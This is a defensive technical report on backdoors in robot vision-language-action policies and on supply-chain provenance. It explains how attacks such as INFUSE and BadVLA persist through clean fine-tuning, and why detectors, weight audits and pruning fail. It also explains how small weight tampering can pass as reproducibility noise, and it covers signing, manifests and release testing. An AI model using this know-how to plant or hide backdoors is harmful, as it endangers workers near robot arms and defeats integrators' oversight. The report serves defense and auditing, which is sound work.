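BadVLA (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model represents images that contain the trigger, but leaves the recorded actions unchanged. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the attack on OpenVLA. The poisoned policies completed 94.0 to 98.6 percent of simulated tasks without the trigger and none with it, across 500 rollouts for each of four sets of tasks. On a real arm running π0.5, the poisoned policy succeeded in 45 of 60 rollouts without the trigger and 2 of 60 with it. A clean policy succeeded in 56 of 60, so a careful acceptance test might have revealed a problem with this poisoned policy.

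In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe INFUSE, an attack by someone in the publisher's position, who can alter the base model before release but has no access to the user's data or training afterwards. They used clean demonstrations to fine-tune models poisoned with INFUSE and models poisoned with BadVLA, as an unsuspecting integrator would.

| Model and test | INFUSE, attack success after clean fine-tuning | BadVLA, attack success after clean fine-tuning |
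|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulation | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO simulation | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv simulation | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, real Franka arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The comparison is a little unfair to BadVLA, which assumes that the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning. But even BadVLA's figures are bad for a defender, because about a third of the attack's effect on the real arm remained after fine-tuning. A separate group, Fu and colleagues, rebuilt INFUSE and fine-tuned the model on clean data. In one set of tasks, the model then completed 488 of 500 without the trigger and none of 500 with it.

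Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations is a weak way to remove a backdoor. It only reduces the policy's error on those demonstrations, and because the trigger never appears in them, that error does not depend on how the policy would respond to the trigger. The backdoor fades only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights that carry it.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues measured how far the weights move. For each part of the model, they averaged the absolute change over its N weights:

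D = (1/N) Σ |θ_after − θ_before|

Fine-tuning changed the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than it changed the part that takes in joint readings and the action head, which turns the model's internal results into movements. INFUSE puts its backdoor in the parts that barely change. When the same team put a backdoor in the parts that change most, clean fine-tuning cut its success rate to 10.8 percent. Fine-tuning does clean the parts it changes, but it leaves most of the model nearly as the publisher made it.

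The integrator could force the image and language parts to change more, but those parts hold the general skills it chose a pretrained model for, and the changes could damage them. Zhou, Wei and colleagues suggest looking for parts that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This seems unlikely to help much by itself, because the same parts also change little in a clean model.

The ratio of 100 to 1,000 also comes from one design, OpenVLA-OFT, which has a separate action head. The original OpenVLA has no action head because its language model outputs actions as tokens, so the ratio may differ for policies like it.

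### What the attack success figures count

The 79.8 percent for INFUSE on the real arm does not mean that the arm carried out a harmful act in four trials out of five. It measures lost task success, by this formula:

attack success = (1 − T_attacked / T_clean) × (N_attacked / N_clean)

In the formula, T is the task success rate with the trigger and N is the rate without it. Each has a value for the attacked policy and for a clean one, and the formula's result cannot exceed 100 percent. In one of the real-world tasks, knocking an object over, the clean policy succeeded 45 percent of the time with the trigger present and the attacked policy 8 percent. Without the trigger, the clean policy succeeded 46 percent of the time and the attacked policy 44 percent. The formula gives (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or 78.6 percent.

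This formula counts both an arm that freezes and an arm that swings at a worker as failures. The experiment therefore shows that INFUSE can stop a robot from doing its job after clean fine-tuning, but not how often an attacker could make the robot do something chosen in advance.

The formula also does not show how poor the policies were to begin with. Averaged over the three real tasks, the clean policy succeeded only 29 percent of the time. With the trigger present, the INFUSE policy succeeded about 5 percent of the time and the BadVLA policy 19 percent. When the task was to put an object in a box, a drop in success from 18 percent to 2 percent gave an attack success rate of 88.9 percent. The simulated results are stronger evidence for persistence because those policies started with success rates above 90 percent on most tasks.

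In their industrial-arm study, Zhang and colleagues counted how often the arm dropped the screw, which was the act the attacker had chosen. They fine-tuned the poisoned sorting policy on increasing amounts of clean data, labelled 2, 4 and 8 percent, and ran five rollouts with the trigger after each. The arm still dropped the screw in four of five rollouts at 2 percent, four at 4 percent and three at 8 percent. It did not complete the sorting task in any of the 15 rollouts.

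Five rollouts are too few to compare the effects of different amounts of data. The policy was also a small model trained on demonstrations of the task, rather than a fine-tuned VLA. Even so, a modest amount of clean data did not remove the backdoor.

### Searching and repairing the weights

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version in *Neural Cleanse*, for image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. The tester picks a label t and searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every clean image x:

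minimise over m and p: Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ|m|

Here p is the patch's pattern, and the mask m determines where the patch covers the image. The error ℓ is small when the classifier f outputs the label t, and the term λ|m| penalises large patches. The tester repeats the search for every label and compares the patch sizes. It takes a large patch to make a clean classifier label any image a stop sign. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the search has probably found a backdoor that someone planted.

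Trigger inversion requires the weights, some clean images and a list of possible targets. A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, one for each label. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at every step, each with 256 possible values, which allows 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible actions. A harmful act usually takes many steps, and the actions in it depend on where the arm and the objects are. The trigger also need not be a flat patch in a fixed place. It could be a mug, which looks different from every angle, or a pose or a phrase, which is not in the image at all. Fu and colleagues did not include trigger inversion in their comparisons, and neither did *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting and removing backdoors in robot policies.

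Weight-difference auditing looks for suspicious changes in parts of a model. The auditor subtracts the weights of a clean base checkpoint from those of the suspect model, ranks the parts by how much they differ, and resets the most changed ones to their clean values. When Fu and colleagues reset 20 percent of the parts, attack success for BadVLA stayed at an average of 99.9 percent. For INFUSE it fell to an average of 60.1 percent, ranging from 20.9 percent on one set of tasks to 98.9 percent on another. Zhou, Wei and colleagues also reset 20 percent and found that attack success was still 90.4 percent. The two teams built their models separately and used somewhat different formulas, so the gap between 60.1 and 90.4 percent may have several causes.

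The need for a clean base model is a more basic problem than these numbers. If the publisher put a backdoor in the base, the integrator has only the tampered copy, and comparing the fine-tuned policy with it would not reveal the backdoor, because both contain it. An integrator who did have a clean base could use that instead. The audit makes more sense when an outside firm has fine-tuned a base that the integrator already trusts, because all the differences then come from that firm's work. Large differences still would not prove tampering, because honest fine-tuning also produces them.

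Pruning removes parts of the network instead of resetting them. Fine-Pruning, a version that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed for classifiers in 2018, runs clean inputs through the model to find units that stay mostly inactive. It assumes that a backdoor uses units that the model rarely needs for normal inputs. It deletes the inactive units and then fine-tunes the model to restore the performance lost to pruning.

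Pruning damaged robot policies too badly to repair. In the only complete test by Fu and colleagues, the pruned INFUSE model completed none of 500 tasks without the trigger and none of 500 with it. Their other runs were incomplete, but success without the trigger was also low, at 43 percent on one set of tasks and close to zero on the rest.

A classifier can lose 1 percent of its accuracy and remain useful, but a policy makes hundreds of predictions in a row. If each of 200 steps had a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake, a robot arm would finish its task only 13 percent of the time. Pruning also shows why a repair should not be judged by attack success alone. Fu and colleagues compute attack success as the share of ordinary task success that the trigger removes. A ruined policy has no task success to lose, so it would score zero, the same as a perfectly cleaned one. They therefore left the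 pruning runs out of their main comparison.

### Testing how the policy responds

Several other checks are applied to the policy's outputs rather than its weights, and all of them require an input that contains the trigger. They can help an integrator decide whether a suspect object is a trigger, but they cannot find triggers that nobody suspects.

STRIP, a 2019 perturbation test designed for classifiers, blends an incoming image with each of a set of other images and runs the classifier on every blend. The predictions normally vary from blend to blend. If the incoming image contains a trigger, they tend to stay the same, because the trigger overrides everything else in the blend. STRIP measures the variation as entropy, which is low when the predictions agree, and flags the image if the entropy falls below a threshold.

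*TMT* tests an adapted version of STRIP on OpenVLA policies with three backdoors: BadVLA, which makes the task fail; GoBA, which sends the arm after a different object; and DropVLA, which opens the gripper. The experimenters first set the threshold with ordinary rollouts from three tasks and tested it on other tasks, then repeated the test with ordinary rollouts from all the tasks.

| Backdoor | Triggered rollouts caught, threshold set on other tasks | Triggered rollouts caught, threshold set on all tasks |
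|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 22.57% | 30.0% |
| GoBA | 4.0% | 80.4% |
| DropVLA | 0.8% | 22.5% |

One reason for the poor results, as GoBA's row shows, is that the threshold was wrong for the unfamiliar tasks, because normal scores differ from task to task. Even on those tasks, STRIP gave a randomly chosen triggered rollout a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one 94 percent of the time. An integrator that sets its threshold on 12 of the fleet's 13 tasks should not expect it to work on the thirteenth.

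The other reasons concern a policy's outputs. A classifier has a single correct label for each input and usually gives one fixed wrong label when triggered, whereas a policy's correct action changes at every step, as does the action the attacker wants. Under GoBA, the arm reaches toward the attacker's object, whether it is on the left or the right, so STRIP has no constant output to detect. Each movement may also be one that the arm makes in normal operation, such as opening the gripper, which is correct above the tray but wrong halfway there.

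TeCo, another test built for classifiers, compares how much of each kind of corruption, such as blur or noise, it takes to change the label. It caught at most 6 percent of triggered rollouts on unfamiliar tasks. *TMT* introduces these adaptations and compares them with its own detector, so STRIP might perform better if someone with a stake in it did the adapting.

A repeated-input test gives a policy the same suspect input twice and checks whether the suspicious action recurs. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) applied the test to SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter policy, after reproducing the State Backdoor attack with its pose trigger. The policy produced the attacker's action on the second input in 79 to 80 percent of cases, well above their 30 percent detection threshold. STRIP missed the same backdoor on both of their datasets.

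That result makes the repeated-input test look more useful than it would be in practice. The experimenters had chosen the attacker's intended action themselves, so they could count a match when the output came close to it. A defender who doesn't know the intended action can see only that the policy responds consistently, which a policy without a backdoor also does.

Comparing action distributions does not require knowing the attacker's aim. The tester collects the policy's actions with and without the suspect object and measures how far apart the two sets are. Syeda and Elmahallawy use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each joint, averaged over the joints:

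KL(P, Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

P(a) is the probability of action a with the object present, and Q(a) is its probability without the object. Identical distributions score zero, and the experimenters treated scores above 1 as a detection. If both distributions were bell curves of the same width, a score of 1 would mean that their averages differed by about 1.4 standard deviations. The State Backdoor scored 109.9 on one dataset and 61.4 on the other.

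A high value shows that the object changes the policy's behaviour, but not that the policy has a backdoor. In the same experiments, a poisoned policy whose attack never succeeded scored 54.3 and 32.2. Clean policies also react to unusual inputs, as the one in *!Imperio, smolVLA* did to the trigger word. The integrator should therefore run the comparison on a second policy with a different history. If only one of the two changes its behaviour when a roll of tape comes into view, the tape is worth investigating as a possible trigger.

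Syeda and Elmahallawy also tested backdoors that act only under a combination of conditions, and found that only some detectors caught them.

### Cleaning with a known trigger

The most successful method so far for cleaning a backdoored model is self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself. *TMT* describes this method alongside its detector. A backdoored policy still behaves well when the trigger is absent, so it can serve as its own teacher.

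The engineer makes two copies of the suspect policy, freezes one as the teacher and trains the other as the student. Two simulated scenes then run side by side, identical except that the second contains the trigger. The teacher sees only the clean scene and chooses an action, and the arms in both scenes carry it out. This keeps the two scenes in step and yields pairs of observations, o without the trigger and õ with it. The student learns to repeat the teacher's clean action in both cases by minimising

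‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(õ) − teacher(o)‖²

The first term preserves ordinary behaviour, and the second trains the student to act as if the trigger were absent. Ordinary fine-tuning has no second term because its data contain no triggers.

| Backdoor | Task success with the trigger, before | Task success with the trigger, after | Change in success without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
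| BadVLA | 0% | 92.2% | −2.2 points |
| GoBA | 0.4% | 94.8% | −0.4 points |
| DropVLA | 0% | 95.5% | +0.4 points |

The method needs observations that contain the trigger, but an integrator who has just downloaded a checkpoint doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one. The method is much more useful after an incident, when camera recordings may show what was on the table as the arm misbehaved. The integrator would then need a simulator that resembles the real cell, or a way to add the object convincingly to recorded images. *TMT* calls its results preliminary, and they come from one set of simulated tasks.

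If a publisher planted two backdoors and the integrator discovered only one, self-distillation would remove only that one. An integrator that finds any deliberate backdoor therefore has good reason to abandon the checkpoint, and to use self-distillation only to keep the production line running while it prepares a replacement.

### Starting from a base with known history

Training a replacement from public robot data is expensive but feasible. Training OpenVLA took 14 days on 64 data-centre graphics processors, or about 21,500 processor-hours. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per processor-hour, one successful run would cost about 43,000 dollars, excluding salaries and failed attempts. The integrator would then know who ran the training and which files they used. It would still know little about what the files contain, because there are too many to watch, or about the older image and language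 models that the training builds on.

A smaller policy avoids much of this. Zhang and colleagues' arms ran a policy trained for its task, apparently on about 50 episodes (the five poisoned ones made up a tenth), and it did its ordinary work well. An integrator whose arms do the same 13 jobs every day may not need a model that understands open-ended instructions. The smaller policy would be less flexible, and Zhang and colleagues' attack shows that it can still be compromised by poisoned demonstrations. But the integrator can watch every demonstration, which it cannot do with a base model's training data.

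An integrator that relies on someone else's training needs more than a description of that training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training runs are not normally repeatable, so an auditor who gets different weights from the same data and code may be unable to rule out foul play. They call for more research on training that others can replicate exactly.

### Backdoors that no examination can find

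Scanners for robot policies are new and will probably improve, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can promise. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every practical test. In their setting, a customer hands the training to an outside firm. The firm returns either an honest model h or a backdoored model h′, and in the second case it keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any input and alter it slightly so that h′ gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

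|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]| is negligible

The test A outputs 1 to flag a suspected backdoor. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than the inverse of any such power. Any test that someone could run in practice would therefore flag the honest model and the backdoored one almost equally often.

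The theorem's scope depends on the tester's access. If the tester can only query the model, the proof applies to any classifier. The hidden behaviour appears only when the input carries a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Even a tester who had the original model for comparison could not feasibly find an input on which the two differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that ordinary software signing also depends on. Someone who examined the network itself might still notice the part that checks signatures.

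When the tester has all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest firm tampers only with these numbers and runs the standard training procedure on honest data. For one such type of network, detecting the tampering would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

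A VLA is far more complicated than these networks, and it outputs movements instead of labels. The theorem also requires an attacker who controls the training, which the publisher of a base model does but the data contractor does not. The proof doesn't show that real backdoors are this well hidden. BadVLA and INFUSE use no cryptography, and some detectors catch them once the trigger is in view. But the theorem does rule out a scanner that could certify any model as free of backdoors, so the integrator should distrust a vendor who offers one.

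The second proof also means that records of honest data and standard code are not enough to establish a model's history, because they would not expose a firm that had tampered only with the random numbers. A complete history must also fix those numbers, preferably drawn from a source the trainer doesn't control, and someone else must be able to repeat the training run.

A later result offers a way around the theorem, because a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from properties of the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input, and the model is right on 99 percent of random inputs but wrong on some that the attacker has chosen. To evaluate a suspect input x, the defender draws a random r, asks the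 model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. For a linear function,

f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

The model never sees x itself. If x + r is as random as r, each query has a 1 percent chance of a wrong answer, so the result is wrong at most 2 percent of the time, whatever x the attacker prepared. Taking the majority of five such results would give a wrong answer less than once in 10,000 times. The paper extends this idea to functions that are close to linear or polynomial. It also shows how to remove every backdoor from a model at once if a few simple wave patterns nearly determine the correct answers. None of these methods requires access to the model's weights.

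They need a task with the right mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that robot control has it. For example, adding a random image to a picture of the fleet's workbench produces a meaningless picture, and knowing the right action for that picture would not help determine the right action for the workbench.

The 2022 paper describes a more modest defence that would run on a robot. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the model's answers, which works if the trigger is a small change and the correct answer varies smoothly. The triggers in the robot experiments are larger changes, so the noise does not hide them. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues added strong noise to the camera images, INFUSE's attack success rate was still 91.5 percent, because a blue mug remains recognisable in a noisy picture.

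## Signing and tracing datasets and weights

No examination can show that a checkpoint is free of backdoors, so the integrator also needs a record of where each file came from and how it was made. The record is useful only if nobody can secretly rewrite it, which digests and digital signatures prevent. They work the same way for demonstrations and checkpoints.

### Digests, trees and signatures

A cryptographic hash function computes a file's digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest for any file, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given digest.

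The choice of hash function matters if the supplier is dishonest. With MD5, an older function, an attacker can prepare two different files that have the same digest. A contractor could submit the honest file for review and supply the other for training. Nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256.

A Merkle tree combines many digests into one. The integrator hashes each of the 2,000 demonstrations, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair:

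parent = H(left ‖ right)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two digests end to end. Each round halves the number of digests, so after 11 rounds only one remains, called the root. Changing any episode changes the root. To prove that an episode belongs to the dataset, the integrator supplies the 11 neighbouring digests along the episode's path to the root, which total 352 bytes. The contractor could check that a recording is in the dataset without seeing any other supplier's work.

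A signer uses a private key to turn a digest into a signature, and anyone with the mathematically linked public key can check that the signature matches the digest. One signature on the root covers all 2,000 demonstrations.

An unsigned digest gives much less protection than a signed one, because someone who can replace a file on a server can usually replace the digest stored beside it. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically checks downloaded files against their checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step for the user.

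### Manifests, logs and verification

A checkpoint usually comes with other files, such as its settings and the table that converts tokens into movements. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition for AI security, advises against signing each file separately. If the fleet's integrator did so, an attacker could combine an old table with new weights, and the arm would move at the wrong scale even though every signature was valid.

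The integrator should instead write and sign a manifest that lists the path and digest of every file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for this. An OMS signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format, and its manifest can include datasets. Signers can use their company's existing certificates, an ordinary key pair or Sigstore's short-lived certificates.

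The manifest must cover everything the robot loads, which may be more than one download. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, every checkpoint of the robot model GR00T loads a second model, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which has its own page on the model hub Hugging Face. A signature that covered only the GR00T files would leave the second model unverified.

A thief or a dishonest employee could also produce valid signatures, so the integrator should record each of its signatures in a transparency log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a software package that implements OMS and is still labeled "alpha", records every signature made through Sigstore in such a log and checks a proof of the entry during verification. The log reveals misuse only if someone reads it, so the integrator needs an alert for unexpected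 entries under its name.

A public log also lets competitors see when the integrator signs a new policy. The package supports private logs, but an insider who runs a private log might rewrite it. The operator can guard against this by keeping its own dated copies of the log's root digest.

The integrator should verify the manifest before each training run and each deployment. Google also recommends a check when a model reaches a hub, and notes that the guarantee holds only if the training system hasn't been compromised. CoSAI recommends deciding which identities to trust, then checking that one of them made the signature, then recomputing the digests. Without the first step, a tampered file signed by a stranger would pass. The software should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list. At an assumed 1 gigabyte per second, hashing a 14-gigabyte checkpoint takes 14 seconds, so a robot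 arm could do it at every start-up.

CoSAI advises signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. Hubs that have adopted signing do it later. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, just before publishing them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's hub, Kaggle, that signs each model at upload with the uploader's identity. Either signature would expose a change made at the hub or afterwards, but not an earlier change by an insider at the publisher.

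Neither account mentions signed robot demonstrations, and NVIDIA's commitment covers its own catalogue, not copies elsewhere. The integrator should therefore prepare for unsigned robot models and datasets. It can hash them on arrival and sign its own manifest, which can be used to check whether they have changed since the download but not to verify their earlier history.

### Records of how a model was made

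A signed manifest establishes that files are unchanged. According to CoSAI, claims about how a model was made, and about properties such as its test scores, need their own signed statements. The in-toto framework gives all these claims a common format. Each in-toto statement identifies its subjects by digest and adds a predicate, which contains information about them. An OMS signature already contains one of these statements, with the model's files as its subjects, and a test report could be another statement about the same digests.

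SLSA defines a predicate for build records and sets three levels of assurance for them. Level 1 requires a record of how the artifact was built. At level 2, a hosted build service must generate and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build scripts. An insider at the fleet's integrator could write a false level 1 record of which demonstrations went into training, but would have to break into the training service to falsify a level 3 record. Sigstore's SLSA tool for models works with GitHub Actions or Google's cloud, so an integrator that trains on its own machines would have to build similar isolation itself.

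A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's parts. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe models and datasets as well as software. If the publisher of a base model announces that someone tampered with it, the integrator can search its inventories for every policy that contains that model. An inventory written by hand after training may be incomplete or wrong. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes two tools that produce stronger records. AIBoMGen creates and signs the inventory during training, including dataset details and file digests. Atlas uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

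### Checkpoints that run code

Some checkpoint formats are dangerous to open. Python's pickle format, which PyTorch has long used for checkpoints, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Loading a malicious pickle file can therefore install malware before the model produces any action. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that permits only certain kinds of object, but that mode has also had security flaws.

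The safetensors format stores only data, so opening a file executes no code. The file's header gives the name, shape and position of each array of weights, and the numbers follow. The weights can still contain a backdoor. Some models also come with Python programs that the loading software runs, and a person has to review those whatever format the weights are in.

CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule for a deployment policy. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the integrator can convert it to safetensors on a computer with no network connection, then sign the converted file and use only that.

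### One checkpoint becomes four

The fleet's base model has 7 billion weights at 2 bytes each, so its file is about 14 gigabytes. Suppose the integrator fine-tunes the model by training an adapter, which leaves the base file unchanged. Three more steps produce the file that the arms run.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Details to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the adapter | Base checkpoint and adapter | Merged checkpoint, 14 GB | Merging code and numerical precision |
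| Quantise to 4 bits | Merged checkpoint and calibration data | Quantised checkpoint, about 3.5 GB plus scales | Precision of each array, digest of the calibration data, software release and build settings |
| Compile for the robot's processor | Quantised checkpoint | Compiled model | Compiler release, processor type and settings |

Merging adds the adapter's changes to the base weights. With LoRA, a common type of adapter, each changed array W becomes

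W′ = W + sBA

where B and A are the adapter's two small matrices and s is a fixed scale. Quantising then rounds the weights to a few levels in small blocks, with a scale for each block. Calibration data can guide the rounding by showing which weights matter most in typical use. Finally, the compiler turns the model into operations for one type of processor.

All three outputs have new digests, so the publisher's signature on the base model covers none of them. Each step needs its own signed statement listing the input digests, the tool, the settings and the output digest. An auditor can start from the compiled model on arm 137 and follow the statements back to the base model, checking that each input matches an earlier output. CoSAI also calls for a new signature after every fine-tuning or quantisation, and places linked signatures at the second of its three maturity levels.

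These statements still depend on the honesty of whoever performed the step. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file as easily as a faithful one. The better check is for someone else to repeat the step and compare digests.

### Where the chain breaks

The chain often breaks at quantisation, because repeating the process can produce different files even without tampering. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, all in GGUF, a format used mainly for running language models on local computers. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. None of the files recorded the software release, compiler or arithmetic settings used for quantisation, and the format has no standard field for them. Only 19 of the accompanying descriptions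 named the software release.

These settings matter because processors round numbers. Many can multiply and add in a single operation that rounds only once. In arithmetic with three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the processor rounds the product first, but 0.0001 if it rounds at the end. Such a difference can make the quantising software choose a different scale for a block, which changes the stored weights.

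Liu and Tsai quantised the same file on two computers with different types of processor. The outputs differed for three of four quantisation types under the default settings. Turning off the combined operation made all four match. The resulting model scored 0.06 percent worse on a standard test of language prediction, a difference that chance could explain.

Descriptions also left out which parts of the model kept higher precision. For one small model, the standard recipe reproduced 260 of the 335 weight arrays, and the publisher's actual recipe reproduced all 335. With the right recipes and arithmetic settings, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight published files on an x86 processor. On an Arm processor they reproduced five, and two of the three failures differed only in how the file stored blocks of zeros. One file, made with an older software release, matched none of the six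 build configurations they tried.

Calibration statistics, which the software computes from calibration data, caused a separate problem. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one set from the same text, the values differed from the published ones by a median of about 5 parts in 100,000, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 arrays. The integrator should therefore keep the calibration statistics themselves, not only the data they came from, and record the statistics' digest.

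An auditor who accepts a close match because a file cannot be reproduced exactly may miss tampering. Liu and Tsai found that small random changes to up to about 0.2 percent of the weights, or 14 million weights in a 7-billion-weight model, could pass as honest variation. Their statistical test also missed a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents its vocabulary.

The experiments covered language models, but robot policies go through the same kinds of conversion. Compiling may be even harder to repeat, because some compilers choose between equivalent routines by timing them on the processor. If each of the 200 arms compiled its own copy, the integrator might have to explain 200 different digests. The integrator should compile once for each type of processor and send the same signed file to every arm that uses it. It should also quantise the weights itself, since downloading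 a quantised version would mean trusting another converter.

### Repeating the training

Training is also a conversion, from demonstrations and a base model to a checkpoint. The record of a run should include the dataset's root digest, the base model's digest, the code version, the settings, the data order and the random seed. If someone else repeats the run and gets a checkpoint with the same digest, that is strong evidence that the recorded inputs produced the original checkpoint.

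Ordinary training runs rarely allow this, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 16-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 twice therefore still gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Graphics processors divide large sums among many threads, which may finish in a different order each time. A tiny difference in one update affects the next, so two runs diverge over thousands of steps. Engineers can require operations that always use the same order and keep the hardware and software identical, but training may be slower, and some operations have no fixed-order version.

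An auditor can check part of a training run without repeating all of it. The trainer saves snapshots at regular intervals and logs their digests, along with the training error, the settings and the episodes used. The auditor then picks some intervals at random and repeats the training in each one. The auditor must pick them after the trainer has logged the digests, because a trainer who knew the choice in advance could cheat only in the other intervals.

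To resume full training with Adam, a widely used optimiser, a snapshot must store a high-precision copy and two running averages for each weight, which take about 12 bytes in total. A snapshot of a model with 7 billion weights therefore takes about 84 gigabytes, and 100 snapshots take about 8.4 terabytes. Snapshots are much smaller for a run that trains only an adapter.

Spot checks also work poorly against brief tampering. If the trainer cheated in one of 100 intervals, an auditor who repeated ten of them would catch it only 10 percent of the time, even with perfectly repeatable training. Liu and Tsai give the general rule that, for a fixed chance of detection, the number of random checks must grow in proportion to N/m, where N is the number of units and m is the number altered.

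Proof-of-training schemes use cryptography so that the verifier doesn't have to repeat the training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites recent work on records that could prove how a model was trained while keeping the details private. The verifier would not need to see the training demonstrations, which could suit a contractor with trade secrets. But the trainer needs far more computing to prove that the calculations were correct than to do them, and early tests used networks with millions of weights instead of billions. A trusted execution environment needs less computing, but the integrator must trust the processor's manufacturer.

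### Following a policy through retraining

After the integrator has collected new demonstrations and retrained the fleet's policy several times, the staff may no longer know which recordings went into which version. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source system that records this. Before training, it freezes the selected episodes in a "dataset lock". Afterwards, it links the checkpoint to that lock, to the policy it was trained from and to the version of the training code.

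The system also logs whether an earlier policy helped to collect the recordings, because a backdoored policy could pass its behaviour to its successor through them. An integrator that discovers a poisoned episode could use the logs to list every later policy that depended on that episode.

Such records are small, averaging 68 kibibytes each across 500 rollouts, compared with 72.6 mebibytes for the raw recording. At those averages, the fleet's 2,000 demonstrations would need about 133 mebibytes of records for 142 gibibytes of recordings.

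AI models write many of these records and decide which episodes are suitable for training, while people review uncertain cases. Before human corrections, the system accepted 2.1 percent of the 194 rollouts that experts had rejected. The experts judged whether episodes were useful for training, so this figure is weak evidence of how the system would handle deliberate poisoning. Its developers have not tested it on distributed fleets or measured how much the provenance records contribute on their own.

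RoboLineage stores a digest with each record. The digest reveals accidental changes to the record, but an insider who can edit both could hide a deliberate one. The integrator should also sign the records and put their digests in the log.

### Poisoned data with a perfect record

Suppose 5 of the contractor's 500 demonstrations are poisoned to plant a backdoor, and the screening misses them. Neither signatures nor the stronger checks would reveal the backdoor. The training service signs an accurate record of the run. A second team repeats the training with the same order of operations and gets the same checkpoint, including the backdoor. Each conversion is also reproducible. The checks correctly find no tampering, because nobody altered a file after the contractor signed it.

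Banerjee and Aarne warn that small amounts of poisoned data become harder to find as datasets grow, and cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. People can use the records to trace bad episodes they have already identified, but the records don't show which episodes are suspect.

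## Testing a new model version before release

Good records show which files went into a checkpoint, but only trials can show how the checkpoint moves an arm. Every change of weights therefore needs new trials, even if the code is unchanged. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared two checkpoints from a single training run. The earlier one folded a towel in 28 of 50 trials, and the later one, after 70,000 more training steps, in 46 of 50. Yet on held-out recordings, the later checkpoint's error in predicting the demonstrator's actions was only 16 percent lower. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), a paper on manipulation policies, states more generally that training and test losses do not indicate whether a policy will succeed.

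### From change to decision

The integrator should first classify the change, because a new base model needs more testing than a recompiled file.

| Change | What may go wrong | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Quantising or compiling approved weights | Slightly different actions, or actions at a different speed | Comparison with the original on recorded observations, then simulation and hardware trials of every task |
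| Fine-tuning on new demonstrations | Lost skills, or a backdoor from poisoned episodes | Simulation and hardware trials of every task, including those without new demonstrations, plus red-team trials |
| New base model | Any of the above, or an inherited backdoor | The same trials as for fine-tuning, plus an examination of the weights |
| Same weights with a new camera, gripper or calibration | Images or movements that no longer match the training data | Hardware trials on the changed equipment |

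An integrator that isn't sure which row applies should choose the one with more testing.

Before anyone sees the new version perform, the integrator writes down the test set and the pass criteria. These include the tasks, the number of trials, what counts as success, which events are dangerous and how much worse than the deployed version the new one may be. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) recommends defining a range of scenes and drawing the test scenes from it at random when the test begins, so that developers cannot tune a policy to them. Other laboratories can recreate the scenes from the random seed.

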